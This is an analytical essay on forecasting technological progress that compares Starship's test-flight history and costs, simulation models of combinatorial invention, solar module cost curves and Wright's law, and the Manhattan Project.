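| 6 | November 2024 | SpaceX diverted the booster to the sea; the ship splashed down |
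| 7 and 8 | January and March 2025 | SpaceX caught both boosters; both ships exploded on the way up |
| 9 | May 2025 | A reused booster exploded; the ship spun out of control |
| 10 and 11 | August and October 2025 | Both ships completed their flights |
| 12 | May 2026 | Booster crashed after engine failures; the ship splashed down |
| 13 | July 2026 | Booster hit the water hard; the ship floated intact |
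| 14 | September 2026 | First orbit, and 26 working satellites released |
| 15 | November 2026 | First catch of a ship; the booster exploded |

SpaceX changed the Starship rocket after nearly every failure. After the first flight, it put a water-cooled steel plate under the launch pad, where the engines had dug a crater. It also began lighting the upper stage's engines before the stages separated. *SpaceX spending on Starship tops 15 billion*, a Reuters report in The Standard, cites hundreds of design changes after test failures.

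The larger redesigns also brought setbacks. Flights 1 to 6 used the first version of the ship, and by the fourth flight SpaceX could bring it down gently. The second version then failed three times in a row. Folhapress' *Segundo voo perfeito do Starship abre nova fase no programa* (October 2025) links those failures to the change of version and left open what surprises the third would bring. One of SpaceX's directors described version 3 as practically "a clean-sheet design", according to The Standard. Its ship has a new propulsion system, partly because of fires on version 2, according to The Space Review's *Starships are meant to eventually fly*.

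Version 3 had different problems. On Flight 12, several booster engines failed, and the booster hit the water at nearly 1,500 kilometres an hour. On Flight 13, only five of the 13 engines needed to land the booster ignited, according to Sibnet.ru's *SpaceX провела испытательный полет корабля Starship*. The ship did much better, splashing down so accurately that Musk said a tower at that spot would have caught it. SpaceX recovered it from the Indian Ocean to take it back to Texas.

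Flight 14 nearly missed its goal because one of the ship's six engines shut down during the climb. SpaceX announced that it would not try for orbit, but went ahead about ten minutes later, after checking the engines it still needed. *SpaceX Report* (David, 2026) reposts the company's summary, which says that SpaceX deliberately had the booster burn through the liquid oxygen left in its main tank. The company wanted to find the limits of the booster's performance before trying to bring one back to the tower.

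On 14 November 2026, the ship from Flight 15 returned to Texas after about 22 hours in space and was caught by the tower. Two months earlier, Musk had put the chance of that at 50 to 60%. The booster had missed its catch the day before. CBS News' *SpaceX pulls off dramatic midair catch of Starship rocket after fiery plunge* reports that it went off course, ran out of fuel and exploded, and quotes Musk blaming slightly weak engines. A SpaceX commentator cited in IBTimes Australia's *SpaceX Catches Starship With Chopsticks for First Time After 14 Orbits* attributed the miss to a low-fuel alarm that cut short an engine burn. These early accounts roughly agree that the booster was short of fuel, but they don't establish why.

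SpaceX has therefore caught three older boosters but no version 3 booster. TuttoTech's *Starship Flight 16 potrebbe arrivare il 16 dicembre* (2026) reports that the next attempt could come as early as 16 December, though SpaceX had not confirmed a date and the flight might slip into 2027.

Starship seems to have improved overall but with several setbacks, rather than compounding steadily. It flew fifteen times in 43 months, an average of about three months between flights, but a forecaster could not have used that average to predict when SpaceX would change the design or how many flights it would then need to recover.

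### Was it faster or cheaper?

The best evidence that rapid rebuilding saves money comes from Falcon 9. The Standard puts its development cost at roughly $400 million. NASA estimated in 2011 that developing the same rocket would have cost about $4 billion with its traditional methods, or $1.7 billion with a more commercial approach. But these figures cover the original single-use rocket. Musk has said that SpaceX spent around a billion dollars more on making the booster reusable, so the $400 million excludes most of the cost of the long series of crashes and repairs. Part of the saving probably came from SpaceX being a small private company with fixed-price contracts, rather than from its tolerance of failure.

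Starship has been much more expensive. SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 that it had spent more than $15 billion on the rocket, including $1.84 billion in 2024 and about $3 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Spent More Than $15 Billion on Starship Rocket* (2026). That is over 37 times the Falcon 9 figure. The company had made 11 full test flights by then, which works out to about $1.4 billion per flight if all programme spending is included. Test cycles may become more expensive once a company prepares for mass production. The former SpaceX executive Hans Koenigsmann told Reuters that SpaceX is taking a risk by building its factory before finishing the rocket, since "every change on the rocket has a change on the factory now too".

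NASA spent about $6.4 billion developing and flying the Saturn V between 1964 and 1973, very roughly $50 billion in today's money. Starship has cost much less so far, but the Saturn V figure includes 13 launches, most of them with astronauts aboard, and Starship has yet to carry anyone. Starship is also supposed to be reusable, unlike the Saturn V. A fair comparison will have to wait until Starship is finished and its total cost is known.

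The Saturn V took less time than Starship to reach orbit. NASA approved it in January 1962 and put it into orbit less than six years later. Starship reached orbit ten years after Musk presented an early design in September 2016, although its first 13 flights deliberately stopped short of orbit. At its peak, Apollo had far more money and people than Starship, so its speed is weak evidence about testing methods.

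Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, is a closer comparison. It announced its New Glenn rocket the same month Musk presented his design, and first flew it in January 2025. New Glenn reached orbit on that flight, 20 months before Starship, and landed its booster on the second, in November 2025. New Glenn is smaller than Starship, and Blue Origin designed only the booster for reuse, so the company had an easier problem to solve. Still, Blue Origin waited until it had a finished rocket and reached orbit sooner than SpaceX, which started flying early. The published record supports rapid rebuilding as a way to save money on Falcon 9, but it does not show that the method is generally faster.

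Starship's progress has also been hard to forecast, even for Musk, who was best placed to do so. In September 2019 he said he wanted to try to reach orbit in less than six months, but SpaceX didn't reach it until seven years later.

### Building an adder from a single part

Starship and Apollo both depended on earlier successes. To see how much such intermediate steps matter, Brian Arthur, an economist who studies technology, and Wolfgang Polak, a computer scientist, built a computer model in which they could remove those steps (*The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, 2004).

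The technologies in their world were logic circuits, which turn patterns of ones and zeros into other patterns. Most runs started with only a NAND gate, which outputs a zero if both its inputs are one and a one otherwise. At each step the program chose up to 12 components at random and wired them together. It then checked the new circuit against a list of needs the researchers had written in advance, such as adding or comparing two numbers. The program kept the circuit, and could use it as a part in later ones, if it came closer to meeting a need than any earlier circuit or did the same job as an existing circuit with fewer components.

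Arthur and Polak's simulation could therefore keep a circuit that only partly met a need. One such circuit, TECH-712, got two of the three output digits right when adding a pair of two-digit binary numbers, and the simulation later fixed the third digit by adding a few components. The simulation progressed mainly by adding new circuits, but it also improved existing ones. When it found a version of a part that used fewer components, it swapped the new version into every circuit that used the old one.

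Within 250,000 steps, or about 20 hours of computer time, the basic version produced circuits that added two four-digit binary numbers, tested whether two such numbers were equal, and combined eight inputs in various ways, though no single run produced all of them. With a shorter list of needs that all helped with addition, the program built an adder for eight-digit binary numbers within 64,000 steps. With the longer list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to build even a four-digit adder. The shorter list led to a particular complex circuit much sooner, but it gave the program a narrower range of parts to build with.

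Pure luck cannot explain the eight-digit adder. It has 16 inputs and 9 outputs. Sixteen inputs can take 2¹⁶, or 65,536, different patterns, and for each pattern a circuit gives one of 2⁹ possible answers. The number of different things that such a circuit could do is therefore

(2⁹)^65,536 = 2^589,824 ≈ 10^177,554

and only one of them is correct addition. A program that tried 250,000 circuits at random would have essentially no chance of finding it.

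Arthur and Polak then removed the full adder from the short list of needs. A full adder is a circuit that adds two binary digits and a carry from the column before, and larger adders are easy to make from it. Without this need on the list, the program failed to find even a two-digit adder in a million steps. Listing the need mattered more than having the finished circuit, because some runs with the full adder on the list found the two-digit adder before the full adder. The program had kept partial solutions to the full-adder problem, and these were useful for building both circuits.

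The intermediate needs also had to lead toward the goal. When the researchers replaced them with random functions of the same size, the program did worse, and it often failed to reach complicated random goals even with the usual intermediate needs. Addition is unusually easy to build up in steps because a large adder repeats the pattern of a small one. If a distant technology has little in common with anything people already want, this result would be a reason for pessimism about reaching it by accumulation.

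In *An Experiment in Evolution*, an excerpt from his book *The Nature of Technology*, Arthur suggests that radar might not have developed without radio and the need for radio communication. He also describes runs of a computer program in which almost nothing happened for long stretches, followed by bursts. A full adder might appear after about 32,000 steps, with two-, three- and four-digit adders soon after it. A count of finished inventions would have shown no progress for most of that time, though the program was collecting partial solutions throughout.

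In *Investigation into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, Suyama and Sato (2020) found a similar pattern with a modified version of the program. They gave it 16 goals, including adders of up to eight digits, and ran it with one, two, four or eight simulated inventors sharing their circuits. New inventions followed repeated S-shaped curves, rising rapidly after each key circuit and then leveling off. Improvements to existing circuits came much more steadily.

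None of their 20 runs with a single inventor met all the goals in 100,000 rounds. With eight inventors, every run met them, taking about 37,000 to 77,000 rounds. This may not show a large benefit from sharing, because eight inventors working for 37,000 rounds make 296,000 attempts between them, nearly three times as many as the single inventor was allowed. Suyama and Sato found that adding inventors sped up the search, but the number of inventions grew proportionally less than the number of inventors.

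Unlike all of these programs, engineers don't search blindly. NASA wanted docking because somebody had worked backwards from a landing. A planner who can see the route can list an intermediate step even if nobody wants it for its own sake. But the planner cannot easily list a step that nobody has thought of, and the failure to find a two-digit adder shows how much one omission can matter.

### A slow build-up and a surge

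A mathematical model can show why a world of combinable parts might seem to stand still and then change very quickly. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, assume that any group of existing items can give rise to a new one. Larger groups do so less often. A group of *i* items produces something new at the rate P × αⁱ, where P and α are positive numbers and α is small. Adding up the rates for all the groups that can be formed from *n* items gives the total rate of invention:

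λₙ = P × ((1 + α)ⁿ − 1)

Every new item raises *n*, so the next one comes sooner. If nothing disappears, the number of items goes to infinity in a finite time. On average, this takes the sum of 1/λₙ over every value of *n* from the starting number upwards.

Steel and colleagues work through an example with 10 items at the start, P = 1 and α = 0.01. The average time to the explosion is 241.73 units, with a standard deviation of 12.26. By their formula, the first new item takes nearly 10 units on average. Growing from 10 items to 100 takes about 195 units, four-fifths of the total, and all later growth fits into the remaining 47. A straight line drawn through the first 150 units of results would therefore badly underestimate later growth.

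The surge is not certain if items can also disappear, as harness shops did after the car arrived. Steel and colleagues ran ten simulations in which each item had a small chance of disappearing at every step. The number of items exploded in seven runs and fell to zero in the other three. Once a run had about 100 items, the explosion followed quickly, but before that the items could still die out.

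Nothing in the real world becomes infinite, and the evidence for the model is loose. It consists of comparisons with the growth in the variety of tools since the Stone Age and with 2,000 years of world economic output. Both have the right general shape, but many other explanations would fit that shape too. The model also counts items without regard to what they do, so it can describe a sudden surge in inventions but can't predict when a particular one will arrive. In Arthur and Polak's simulation, some complicated needs stayed unmet no matter how many circuits the program had collected.

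The two models also differ on how far ahead developers can reach. Steel and colleagues write that the Space Shuttle was already a possible next step when Robert Goddard was trying to invent rocketry in the early twentieth century. That seems much too generous. Goddard's rockets were an ancestor of the Shuttle, but engineers first needed decades of work on larger rockets, better materials and computers, and most of those had to be worth making before anyone could use them to build a Shuttle.

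### Who pays for the steps

Arthur and Polak's program rewards a step by keeping the resulting circuit, but in spaceflight somebody has to pay for each step. Almost no one would have bought a spacewalk or a docking in 1965, and NASA could work through its list only because the US government wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. Falcon 9 did not depend on a distant goal in the same way, because delivering satellites was profitable whether or not the booster survived, and a booster that survived was worth money at once. Starship did not begin deliveries until its fourteenth flight, and before then it relied on money from SpaceX's investors, SpaceX's other businesses and NASA.

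A reward for the final goal can also end once someone reaches it. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972, and NASA stopped building the rockets and landers that had taken them there. In the circuit simulation, useful parts remain available without upkeep, but a country that wants to keep the ability to build Moon rockets has to keep paying its engineers and suppliers.

NASA is now rebuilding the capability in much the same order, repeating the steps of Apollo 8, 9 and 11. KIOS's *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026) reports that four astronauts flew around the Moon in April 2026, that a crew is to practise docking with one or both of the new landers in Earth orbit in 2027, and that a landing could follow as soon as 2028. One of the landers is a version of Starship, so part of NASA's plan depends on how quickly SpaceX can finish reworking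 the rocket.

That lander must be refuelled in orbit, which SpaceX has never attempted. The ship uses most of its propellant to reach orbit, so several tankers must refill it before it can leave for the Moon. Few customers want orbital refuelling for its own sake, but NASA has already paid SpaceX billions of dollars towards a lander that cannot work without it. A forecaster who expects a distant technology to arrive through added capabilities should ask who would pay for each missing step if the final goal were still twenty years away. If nobody would, the forecast depends on a sponsor who will keep paying for the goal itself.

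## Solar cells: steady improvement from repeated trial and error

A solar cell turns sunlight directly into electricity. Solar cells already worked in the 1950s, but hardly anyone would pay the price, and engineers have been making the same product cheaper ever since. Solar power therefore fits the iterative model well, although many improvements began as separate inventions in other industries. Solar engineers also had an advantage over NASA because a cheaper cell had immediate value.

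### From $1,910 a watt to 82 cents

Manufacturers sell solar cells in panels, or modules, and price them by the watt of power they generate in full sunlight. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the price in 1956 at $256 a watt, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. The first practical use came two years later, on the Vanguard I satellite. By 2013 a watt of modules cost 82 cents, about 1/2,330 of the 1956 price after adjusting for inflation. MIT's *Surprisingly diverse innovations led to dramatically cheaper solar panels* (2025) reports that the price has fallen by more than 99% since the 1970s alone.

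Around 1980 a watt cost roughly $29 in 2015 dollars. The price had fallen about 65-fold in the previous 24 years, and it fell another 35-fold in the next 33. These ratios are rough because they combine two sources, but the second ratio agrees with Farmer and Lafond's estimate that modules have become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980. The product stayed much the same throughout. MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power* shows a 1988 installation beside a modern one and notes that the basic technology is the same.

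The price of solar electricity fell more slowly than the price of modules, because owners also pay for mounting, wiring, permits and labour. In 2013, power from German solar plants cost between 9 and 16 US cents per kilowatt-hour. A year later, a Dubai utility accepted a bid of 6 cents for power from a new solar plant, while the agreed price for Britain's planned Hinkley Point nuclear station was about 14 cents. This comparison understates the cost of solar power, since panels produce nothing at night and storage costs extra.

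A working first version does not guarantee the kind of progress seen in solar cells. The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, and nuclear electricity has since become two or three times more expensive. Coal costs about the same as it did in 1890, after adjusting for inflation.

### Inventions from other industries

Jessika Trancik's research group at MIT has tried to trace the fall in solar costs to individual inventions. In *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025) started from an equation for the cost of a solar installation. In that equation, the cost of a module depends on how much silicon goes into each cell, the price of silicon and other materials, the size of the factory, the share of cells that are usable, and how much sunlight they convert. The researchers searched papers, patents and industry reports for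 innovations since 1970 that had changed at least one quantity in the equation. They found 81. About half affected the modules, and the rest affected other parts of an installation.

Many of the ideas that improved solar cells came from the semiconductor and electronics industries. Chipmakers already grew large single crystals of silicon by dipping a seed crystal into molten silicon and pulling it out. Makers of electronic circuits printed metal contacts through a screen, but most of their silver pastes did not suit a silicon surface, so solar researchers had to develop new ones. Makers of optical equipment had long used coatings that reduce reflection from glass, but solar companies needed coatings that would last outdoors. Other ideas started within the solar industry, including half-cut cells and electronics that keep panels at the voltage that produces the most power.

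The wire saw, which manufacturers adopted in the 1980s, cuts a block of silicon into thin slices called wafers and wastes less silicon than the older circular blade. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that it lowered the cost of a module from $29 to $24 a watt. Silicon savings account for $4.66 of the reduction and faster production for another 62 cents. But the saw needed years of rework. Thinner wafers were harder to handle and clean, so factories lost more of them. The wires and cutting fluids also cost more than the old saw's supplies until the mid-1990s.

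To a manufacturer, this history looks like a series of additions, but a buyer would have seen the same product getting cheaper. The iterative description is more useful to a forecaster because no single invention delayed the product. If the wire saw had arrived ten years later, panels would have been more expensive for those ten years, but they would still have worked. NASA, by contrast, could not land on the Moon until its lander was ready.

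Kavlak and colleagues consulted only a few experts and do not claim their list is complete. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from the number of inventions of each kind, since one entry may cover a dozen smaller advances. Some savings involved no invention. They roughly estimated that, for materials other than silicon, bulk discounts and the clustering of factories saved more between 2010 and 2018 than any one innovation, though this result depends on assuming that all the causes behind each saving contributed equally.

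Solar power needed sponsors while panels were still expensive. MIT, reporting on an earlier analysis, says that government policies to build markets around the world played a critical role. Kavlak and colleagues argue that this support also paid for adapting inventions from other industries. But the sponsors were buying panels that produced electricity, and they could decide each year whether to continue, depending on the price.

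### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who was not related to Wilbur and Orville, published a study of what aeroplanes cost to build. He found that the cost of each one fell by a constant percentage whenever the total number ever built doubled. Researchers now call this pattern Wright's law, and the graph of it an experience curve. If *y* is the total number of units made so far and *c* is the cost of the next one, then

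c(y) ∝ y^(−α)

where the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to" and α (alpha) measures how fast the cost falls. Doubling *y* multiplies the cost by 2^(−α). This fraction is the *progress ratio*, so a lower ratio means faster improvement. A typical reported ratio is 80%, which corresponds to an α of about 0.32.

Suppose that the 100th panel from a factory costs $100. At a progress ratio of 80%, the 200th costs $80, the 400th $64 and the 800th about $51. Reaching $10 takes a little more than ten doublings, or nearly 128,000 panels in total. Each doubling brings the same percentage gain, like the cycles in the earlier worked example, but requires twice as many panels as the one before. A young industry can therefore complete several doublings in a few years, while a mature one may need decades for the next.

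### Why improvements become harder to find

The economist John Muth proposed an explanation for the pattern described by Wright's law in 1986, and *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) extended it. Muth imagined a product with only one part and an engineer who proposes new designs at random, keeping a design only if it is cheaper than the current one. In the simplest case, the initial cost is 1, and the cost of each new design is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

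After *t* attempts, the cost is the lowest of *t* random numbers. For it to be higher than some value *x*, every one of the *t* designs must have cost more than *x*. Each design does so with probability 1 − x, and the draws are independent, so

P(cost > x) = (1 − x)^t

The average of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1 equals the area under this curve from 0 to 1. The average cost after *t* attempts is therefore

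c(t) = ∫₀¹ (1 − x)^t dx = 1/(1 + t)

The cost averages one half after one attempt, a tenth after nine and a hundredth after 99.

Progress slows because better designs become harder to find as the cost falls. When the present cost is *c*, a random design beats it with probability *c*, and a design that beats it cuts the cost in half on average. At a cost of 0.1, one attempt in ten succeeds, and at 0.05 only one in twenty. The average percentage gain from a success stays the same, but each halving of the cost doubles the expected wait for the next success. In 1,000 attempts, the engineer can expect only seven or eight improvements.

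For large *t*, 1/(1 + t) is almost the same as 1/t. If the number of attempts is proportional to the number of units made, 1/t is Wright's law with α equal to 1 and a progress ratio of 50%. Most real products improve much more slowly.

### Parts that depend on one another

McNerney and colleagues allow for two things that can make progress slower than in the example above. First, cheap designs can be rarer, as they can in Muth's result. The chance that a random design for a part costs less than *c* is proportional to c^γ, where the exponent γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to improve a single part. When all costs are equally likely, γ is 1, and about one random design in ten costs less than a tenth of the maximum. When γ is 2, only about one in a hundred does.

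Second, changing one part can affect others, as when thinner wafers caused trouble in the later steps of a solar factory. Let *d* be the number of parts whose costs change when an engineer changes one part, including that part. At each attempt, the engineer picks a part at random, draws new costs for the *d* affected parts and keeps the changes only if their combined cost falls.

Once the cost is low, an attempt succeeds only if all *d* new costs come out low together. The chance of one doing so is proportional to c^γ, so the chance of all *d* doing so is proportional to c^(γd). A success removes some fraction of the cost on average. Multiplying the two gives the average change per attempt, where *K* is a constant:

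dc/dt ≈ −K × c × c^(γd) = −K c^(γd + 1)

The solution, after many attempts, is

c(t) ∝ t^(−1/(γd)), so α = 1/(γd)

α does not depend on the total number of parts. A product with more parts improves more slowly at first, but in the long run it improves as fast as a product with fewer parts that are equally interdependent.

In most real products, some parts are connected to more parts than others, so a single *d* can't describe them all. McNerney and colleagues replace it with *d\**, the *design complexity*. For each part, they consider all the changes that would alter its cost and find the one that disturbs the fewest parts, which is the part's easiest route to improvement. They then count the parts that this change disturbs. The largest count across all parts is *d\**, and the general formula is α = 1/(γd\*).

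| γd\* | α | Progress ratio | Attempts needed for a tenfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 10 times as many as so far |
| 2 | 1/2 | 71% | 100 times |
| 3 | 1/3 | 79% | 1,000 times |
| 4 | 1/4 | 84% | 10,000 times |

When γd\* is 3, the progress ratio is 2^(−1/3), or about 79%, close to the typical 80%. γd\* would be 3, for example, if all costs were equally likely, which makes γ equal to 1, and every change affected three parts.

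The match is encouraging but is weak evidence, because nobody had measured γ or *d\** for the products with an 80% ratio, and the model can produce any ratio with suitable values for both. Engineers often chart which parts of a design affect which others, so McNerney and colleagues suggested that researchers could calculate *d\** from these charts and check whether products with a higher *d\** had improved more slowly. But γ is hard to measure separately and may vary between industries.

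The model also leaves out much of what solar engineers did. Its engineer guesses blindly and learns nothing from her failures. Unlike Arthur and Polak's circuit builder, she can't add a part or borrow a tool from another industry. She can only rework the parts she has, which makes this a nearly pure version of the iterative model.

### One stubborn part and a staircase

The same model may explain why some technologies improve smoothly and others in jumps. McNerney and colleagues simulated products with seven parts, running each design 50,000 times. In one design, four parts tied as the hardest to improve, and the easiest way to improve each one affected two parts. These four eventually made up most of the cost. Because they improved at different times, the total cost fell fairly steadily.

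In another design, improving one part meant changing at least four parts at once, while improving any of the other six meant changing at most two. Those six became so cheap that this one accounted for nearly the whole cost. Almost every attempt to improve it failed, so the total cost stayed flat for a long time. Then a rare success made the part much cheaper, and the total dropped steeply before going flat again. The drops came at random times, so two runs of the same design could look quite different.

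An observer could easily conclude that progress had ended when costs were flat, or expect far too many further drops just after seeing one. Unlike the five-part machine described earlier, a solar cell works throughout its development, and its slowest-improving part affects only how quickly and evenly it gets cheaper.

A flat stretch can have other causes, though. Solar costs rose for a time in the 2000s, partly because materials became more expensive. Industry experts expected the rise to be brief, and prices were falling quickly again within a few years.

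### Which formula forecasts best

Wright's law has several rivals. The best known is a generalisation of Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the generalised version, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year, however many units people make. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date, used it to forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

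| Formula | What the cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Total ever made | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Total made up to a year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close behind; somewhat worse far ahead |
| Goddard | Yearly production | Worst over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Total and yearly production | Worse far ahead |
| Nordhaus | Time and total ever made | Fitted the past well but forecast badly |

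The first five formulas differed little in accuracy. Errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between formulas. More complicated formulas did no better. Nagy and colleagues dropped the Nordhaus formula from the final comparison because its errors were large and inconsistent.

Wright's and Moore's laws performed alike for a reason that Devendra Sahal had worked out in 1979. Suppose that the total ever made grows exponentially, so that y = e^(gt), where *g* is the growth rate and *t* is now measured in years. Putting this into Wright's law gives

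c ∝ (e^(gt))^(−α) = e^(−αgt)

which is Moore's law. With a progress ratio of 80%, for example, the total has to grow by about 36% a year for the cost to fall by roughly 10% a year. Nagy and colleagues found that production did grow roughly exponentially for almost all of their technologies, so the data could hardly distinguish the two laws.

The laws make different predictions when production growth changes. If yearly output levelled off, total output would take longer and longer to double. Wright's law would then predict slower progress, but Moore's law would not. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) studied 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* They show that Wright's law can predict much better than Moore's only if production growth fluctuates a great deal, which it seldom did in their data.

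This leaves open whether making more panels causes the price to fall. Buyers want more of a product when it gets cheaper, so falling prices must also cause some of the growth in production. Lafond and colleagues also cite research in which technologies improved rapidly before commercial production began. A forecaster who only wants next decade's price can ignore the question if growth continues as before. It matters to a government that buys panels to make them cheaper, because that policy works only if production itself lowers the cost.

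The tests probably also overstate how accurate Wright's law would be in a real forecast. Lafond and colleagues predicted costs using the true later production figures. A real forecaster would have to estimate future production too, which would add more error.

### How far off a forecast will be

A forecast is much more useful if it comes with an honest range. Farmer and Lafond worked out how the range should widen with time. They treated cost as a random walk, in which each year brings the usual percentage change plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. In the simplest version, the expected squared error is

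K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ (tau) is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. They measure the error in logarithms, so being twice too high counts the same as being twice too low. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks adding up. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it grows much faster. For a forecast ten years ahead based on five yearly changes, the terms are 10 and 20. With 33 yearly changes, the second shrinks to about 3.

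Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. They made more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only six years of prices. Actual squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicted, apparently because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After they adjusted for this, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well. In the longest forecasts, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied.

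Farmer and Lafond estimated that solar module prices fell by 10% a year, with a typical shock of 15%. With shocks that large, the price should rise in about one year out of four despite the downward trend. Putting their figures into the adjusted formula gives a middle forecast of about 15 cents a watt in 2030, with a 95% range from 2 cents to about $1.20. Their own estimate of the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 was roughly 5%. More than thirty years of data therefore supported a confident forecast that the price would fall, but only a vague forecast of how far.

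These ranges are reliable only for technologies that resemble the ones tested. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs were not clearly falling, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster with only a few years of data on a new technology would not know which group it belonged to. The remaining 53 varied greatly. Each year, the cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half, while the cost of milk fell by about 2%. Farmer is also an author of all three studies, which used overlapping data, so they are closer to one body of evidence than to three.

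### Experts and official scenarios

Expert forecasts are harder to score, because few experts state a range or publish forecasts regularly. The clearest record in Farmer and Lafond's paper is for nuclear power in the United States, where cost forecasts were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Experts may share the same information, follow one another or have an interest in the answer. A trend has none of these biases, but it would not have revealed the runs of bad luck or regulatory changes that experts can sometimes foresee.

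Farmer and Lafond compared the trend in solar energy's growth with a scenario from the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy policy. In the agency's scenario, renewables would grow unusually fast, and solar panels would generate 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. If solar energy kept growing at its past rate, it would supply 20% of all energy use, not just electricity, by 2027.

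The comparison shows how far apart the two methods were, but not that the agency was wrong. The agency's scenario is for 2050, and the trend is a weak standard for judging it. A share of energy use cannot grow exponentially for long, because it cannot exceed 100%. Farmer and Lafond had tested their method on costs and had not yet developed one for production, so the 2027 figure lacks the support that their price forecast has.

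Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues expected electricity from home solar systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they expected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The Dubai bid had already reached 6 cents by 2014. That fits their forecast but doesn't really test it, because the bid was for a large plant in a very sunny place, where power costs much less than it does from panels on an average roof.

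### No curve before the first success

An experience curve forecasts the cost of something that people already make. Wright's law predicts cost from the total number of units made, so it gives no cost before the first unit exists. In 1961 NASA could not have drawn such a curve for Moon landings, and Muth's model does not explain how to find a first design that works. The evidence has the same limit, because Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten years of data on both cost and production. Their tests therefore could not include an invention that never worked, or one that took fifty years to start working. Forecasts that extend a trend in AI capability likewise depend on whether the trend measures the ability being forecast.

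*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* describes the poor record of MIT's magazine *Technology Review* at predicting breakthrough technologies, and attributes it partly to a belief that new products come mainly from scientific advances. It suggests instead looking for technologies that are improving rapidly, such as electronic components, and asking what they will soon make affordable.

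Cost curves can help with that question. Farmer and Lafond imagine a competitor to solar modules that costs a third as much in 2013 and never gets cheaper on average. Solar prices have to fall by a factor of three to catch up, and at 10% a year this takes

T = ln 3 / 0.10 ≈ 11 years

so the two should cost the same in about 2024. The formula gives only an even chance that solar will be cheaper by then. Even if the competitor's price never moved at all, the chance would still be only about 78% in 2033.

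## Nuclear weapons: a first version that already worked

Solar cells spent decades as working products that few people could afford, but the atomic bomb had no such period. The United States exploded its first nuclear device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and within 24 days it had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The iterative model fits badly because nobody had an earlier, cruder bomb to improve. The incremental model fits a little better, since the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the bombs, had to supply several missing parts. But it pursued rival versions of those parts at the same time and reworked some of them repeatedly without setting off a nuclear explosion.

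### Why there was no feeble first bomb

In nuclear fission, a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium or plutonium atom. This releases energy and a few more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. Let *k* be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If a reaction starts with *N* fissions, the number taking place *n* rounds later is

N × kⁿ

With a *k* of 0.99, the reaction shrinks to less than 1/20,000 of its starting size after 1,000 rounds. With a *k* of 1.01, it grows about 21,000-fold. A small piece of uranium loses too many neutrons through its surface to keep a reaction going. The *critical mass* is the smallest amount that can sustain one.

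A bomb-maker therefore cannot use a tenth of the material and get a tenth of the explosion. Katja Grace (2015) of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, argues in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that this ruled out weak early bombs. A reader objected that weak bombs are possible, citing the Davy Crockett, a later American weapon with the force of about 10 tons of TNT. But its projectile weighed only about 35 kilograms, so it was still nearly 300 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. A bomb that misfires can be weaker, but nobody would have designed a bomb to misfire.

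*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) puts more weight on the circumstances. The project needed a usable weapon quickly and in secret, and its materials were extremely scarce. Its scientists therefore solved many practical problems before they tested the basic principle. Korzekwa thinks that without those pressures, it would probably have been easier to build a test device first, and that this device would most likely have been useless as a weapon.

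Physics explains why even a clumsy bomb was enormously powerful, but not why the first bombs were small enough to fit inside an aircraft. The scarcity of fissile material helps explain why nobody built a bulkier one to learn from. The Hiroshima bomb took nearly all the enriched uranium the United States had, and the project used the bomb without testing the design because a test would have consumed it.

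### What the Manhattan Project built first

Reactors did go through crude versions. In the autumn of 1942, Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago built 16 experimental piles of uranium and graphite, all too small to sustain a chain reaction, and measured how neutrons behaved in them. On 2 December, a larger pile sustained a chain reaction at about half a watt. Less than two years later, engineers at Hanford, in Washington State, started a reactor designed for 250 million watts. It soon shut down because a by-product of fission was absorbing its neutrons. The engineers fixed this by loading more uranium into spare channels they had included in the design.

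Hanford's reactors made plutonium. Factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, raising the share of the kind that fissions easily above its natural 0.7%. The project built plants for three enrichment methods because nobody knew which would work, and in 1945 it used all three in sequence. Grace puts the cost of these parallel efforts at around half the project's budget. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* cites estimates of $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 dollars for the whole project, with about 90% spent on factories and fissile material.

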